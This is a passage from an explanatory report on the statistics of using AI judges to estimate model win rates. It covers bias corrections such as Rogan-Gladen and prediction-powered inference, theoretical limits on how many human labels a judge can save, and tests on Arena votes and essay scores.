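Rogan-Gladen is therefore the better choice when the labels come from elsewhere and there is good reason to think the accuracy rates are constant. For win rates there is usually no such reason, so it is safer to have people label some of each new candidate's comparisons.

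Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct. If the annotators skim the answers and favor a confident tone, the corrected win rate will have the same bias.

### Tests on real votes

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on their three pairs of models, each with between 414 and 494 Arena votes. They treated a random tenth of the votes as the available labels, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the example they plot, GPT-4o-mini's judgments gave Claude too high a raw win rate on all three pairs. For three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the ordinary 90 per cent range around the raw score never contained the human win rate.

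The corrected ranges usually did contain it, but they were wide. Rogan-Gladen ranges were 76 to 96 points wide on average, so they excluded little. Ranges from prediction-powered inference were 35 to 44 points wide, and those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide.

Even the narrowest of these ranges is no better than the one from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, which by the standard formula would be about 24 to 26 points. The corrections removed the judge's bias, but its verdicts on the other 90 per cent of the comparisons apparently added no useful precision.

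Lee and colleagues got narrower ranges when they applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to older Arena votes for six models from 2023. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model. The 95 per cent ranges were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the human win rate at least 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the correction works when the labels are for the candidate being evaluated, but it doesn't show whether the judge's accuracy rates for one candidate also hold for a new one.

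They also checked how often, across 100 random splits of the votes, each method ranked all six models in the same order as people did.

| Judge | Votes used as labels (%) | Correct order, raw (%) | Correct order, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 86 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 61 | 75 |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so correcting its results with few labels mostly added noise. The correction helped with four times as many labels, though the raw result was also worse in that row, presumably because fewer votes were left to score the models on. These models were also easy to rank, since those next to each other in the ranking had human win rates at least 5.8 points apart.

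### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any correction of this kind could achieve. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between people's verdicts and the judge's on the same comparisons. However many prompts the judge marks, each human label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate wins, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels, so a developer who needed 1,000 would still need 500.

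The proof has several conditions.

- **No bias.** The correction must be right on average whatever the judge's accuracy rates are. A developer who assumes that the rates are already known can save more labels, but gets the wrong answer if the assumption is false.
- **Random labelling.** People label a random sample. Dividing the prompts into groups first could do better, but when Dorner and colleagues tried this on 57 subjects of the multiple-choice test MMLU, the judge rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.
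- **Win-or-lose verdicts.** For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference.
- **A strong candidate.** The judge's agreement with people must be no higher than the candidate's win rate with them. This can fail when a good judge marks a weak candidate, or when judging is much easier than the task itself.

A candidate with a win rate near the ceiling almost always meets the last condition. If people prefer it 95 per cent of the time, the limit applies unless the judge agrees with them on more than 95 per cent of comparisons. Judges agree with Arena's voters on only about 75 per cent, even when ties are excluded.

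High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that always picks this candidate agrees with people 95 per cent of the time, but its verdicts never vary, so they don't show which prompts the candidate loses on.

The table shows the most a judge could contribute if both its accuracy rates were 0.9, and how high both rates would need to be to double the value of the labels.

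| Human win rate (%) | Most that 100 labels can be worth | Accuracy needed to double their value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 278 | 85 |
| 80 | 214 | 89 |
| 90 | 164 | 93 |
| 95 | 134 | 96 |
| 98 | 114 | 98 |

The judge helps less near the ceiling because most of the losses it reports are mistakes. At a human win rate of 95 per cent, the candidate loses on five of every 100 prompts. The judge finds 4.5 of these losses on average, but it also reports losses on 9.5 prompts where people preferred the candidate.

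The last column also gives the accuracy at which the Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes more precise than the labels alone. If the judge can mark unlimited prompts, its variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of the labels alone, so it is smaller only when ρ² is above one half. Whenever Dorner and colleagues' conditions hold, a developer would do at least as well by ignoring the judge as by using this correction with labels from the same comparisons. PPI++ avoids this problem, at least with large samples, by giving a poor judge little weight.

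Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Arena comparisons involving the old model Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels. On AlpacaEval, however, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests, using GPT-4 as a judge did not double the value of the labels for any of six models on MT-bench. On MMLU, judges did so only for the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices helped a little, and slightly more than doubled the labels' value for one more model, Llama 3 70B.

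These were models from 2024 and earlier, but newer judges don't necessarily do better on Arena's votes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with voters on 68.3 per cent of 39,716 comparisons without ties. If a candidate's win rate is near 50 per cent and the judge is equally accurate on its wins and losses, adding the judge's verdicts to 100 human labels would be as informative as having at most 116 human labels alone. Part of the disagreement comes from voters' own inconsistency, so careful annotators might agree with the judge more often, which would make it more useful.

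### Correcting the gap between two candidates

Developers often care more about the gap between two candidates than about either win rate. If the judge overstates both win rates by 8 points, the gap is already right, but if it overstates only one, the developer needs human labels for both candidates. People can label both candidates' answers to the same randomly chosen prompts, and the developer can then apply prediction-powered inference directly to the gap.

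In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting each of two experimental conditions with its own accuracy rates reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2. But with only 48 labelled items per condition, the uncertainty range for the corrected difference included zero, so it is unclear whether any difference remained.

A judge that agrees well with people can still produce a false difference. In simulations for *evalstats*, a statistics package released in September 2026, Arawjo found that when the judge was strongly biased, tests on its uncorrected win-or-lose verdicts could report a difference where none existed about 37 per cent of the time, even with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The usual target for such false positives is 5 per cent.

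Arawjo also tried the package on 860 student essays about four topics. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47), but the average score from six AI judges did show one (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored essays on one topic too high. The judges agreed with the raters well enough that many researchers would have trusted the judges' result.

With 30 human-scored essays per topic, prediction-powered inference removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected test reported a difference 5 per cent of the time, which is the expected false-positive rate. Testing the 30 human scores alone avoided false findings just as well, but adding the judges' scores made the result about as precise as 47 human scores would.

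Arawjo recommends at least 15 labels per candidate, preferably 30, and advises against using a judge if ρ² is below about 0.2. The labels must also be separate from any the developer used to improve the judge's instructions. Otherwise the judge will do better on the labelled comparisons than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

Thirty human labels are too few to show which of two closely matched candidates is better. Suppose both candidates win about half the time and their results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5. To estimate the difference between their win rates with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, people would have to label both candidates' results on about 1,070 prompts. If using an AI judge made each label as informative as two, about 530 prompts would be enough.

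A small set of human labels is much better at catching a large error. In the November 2026 comparison of stories, the AI judge gave the reasoning models a win rate 43 points higher than people did. A hundred human labels have a margin of error of at most 10 points, so they can expose a gap that size without a correction formula.
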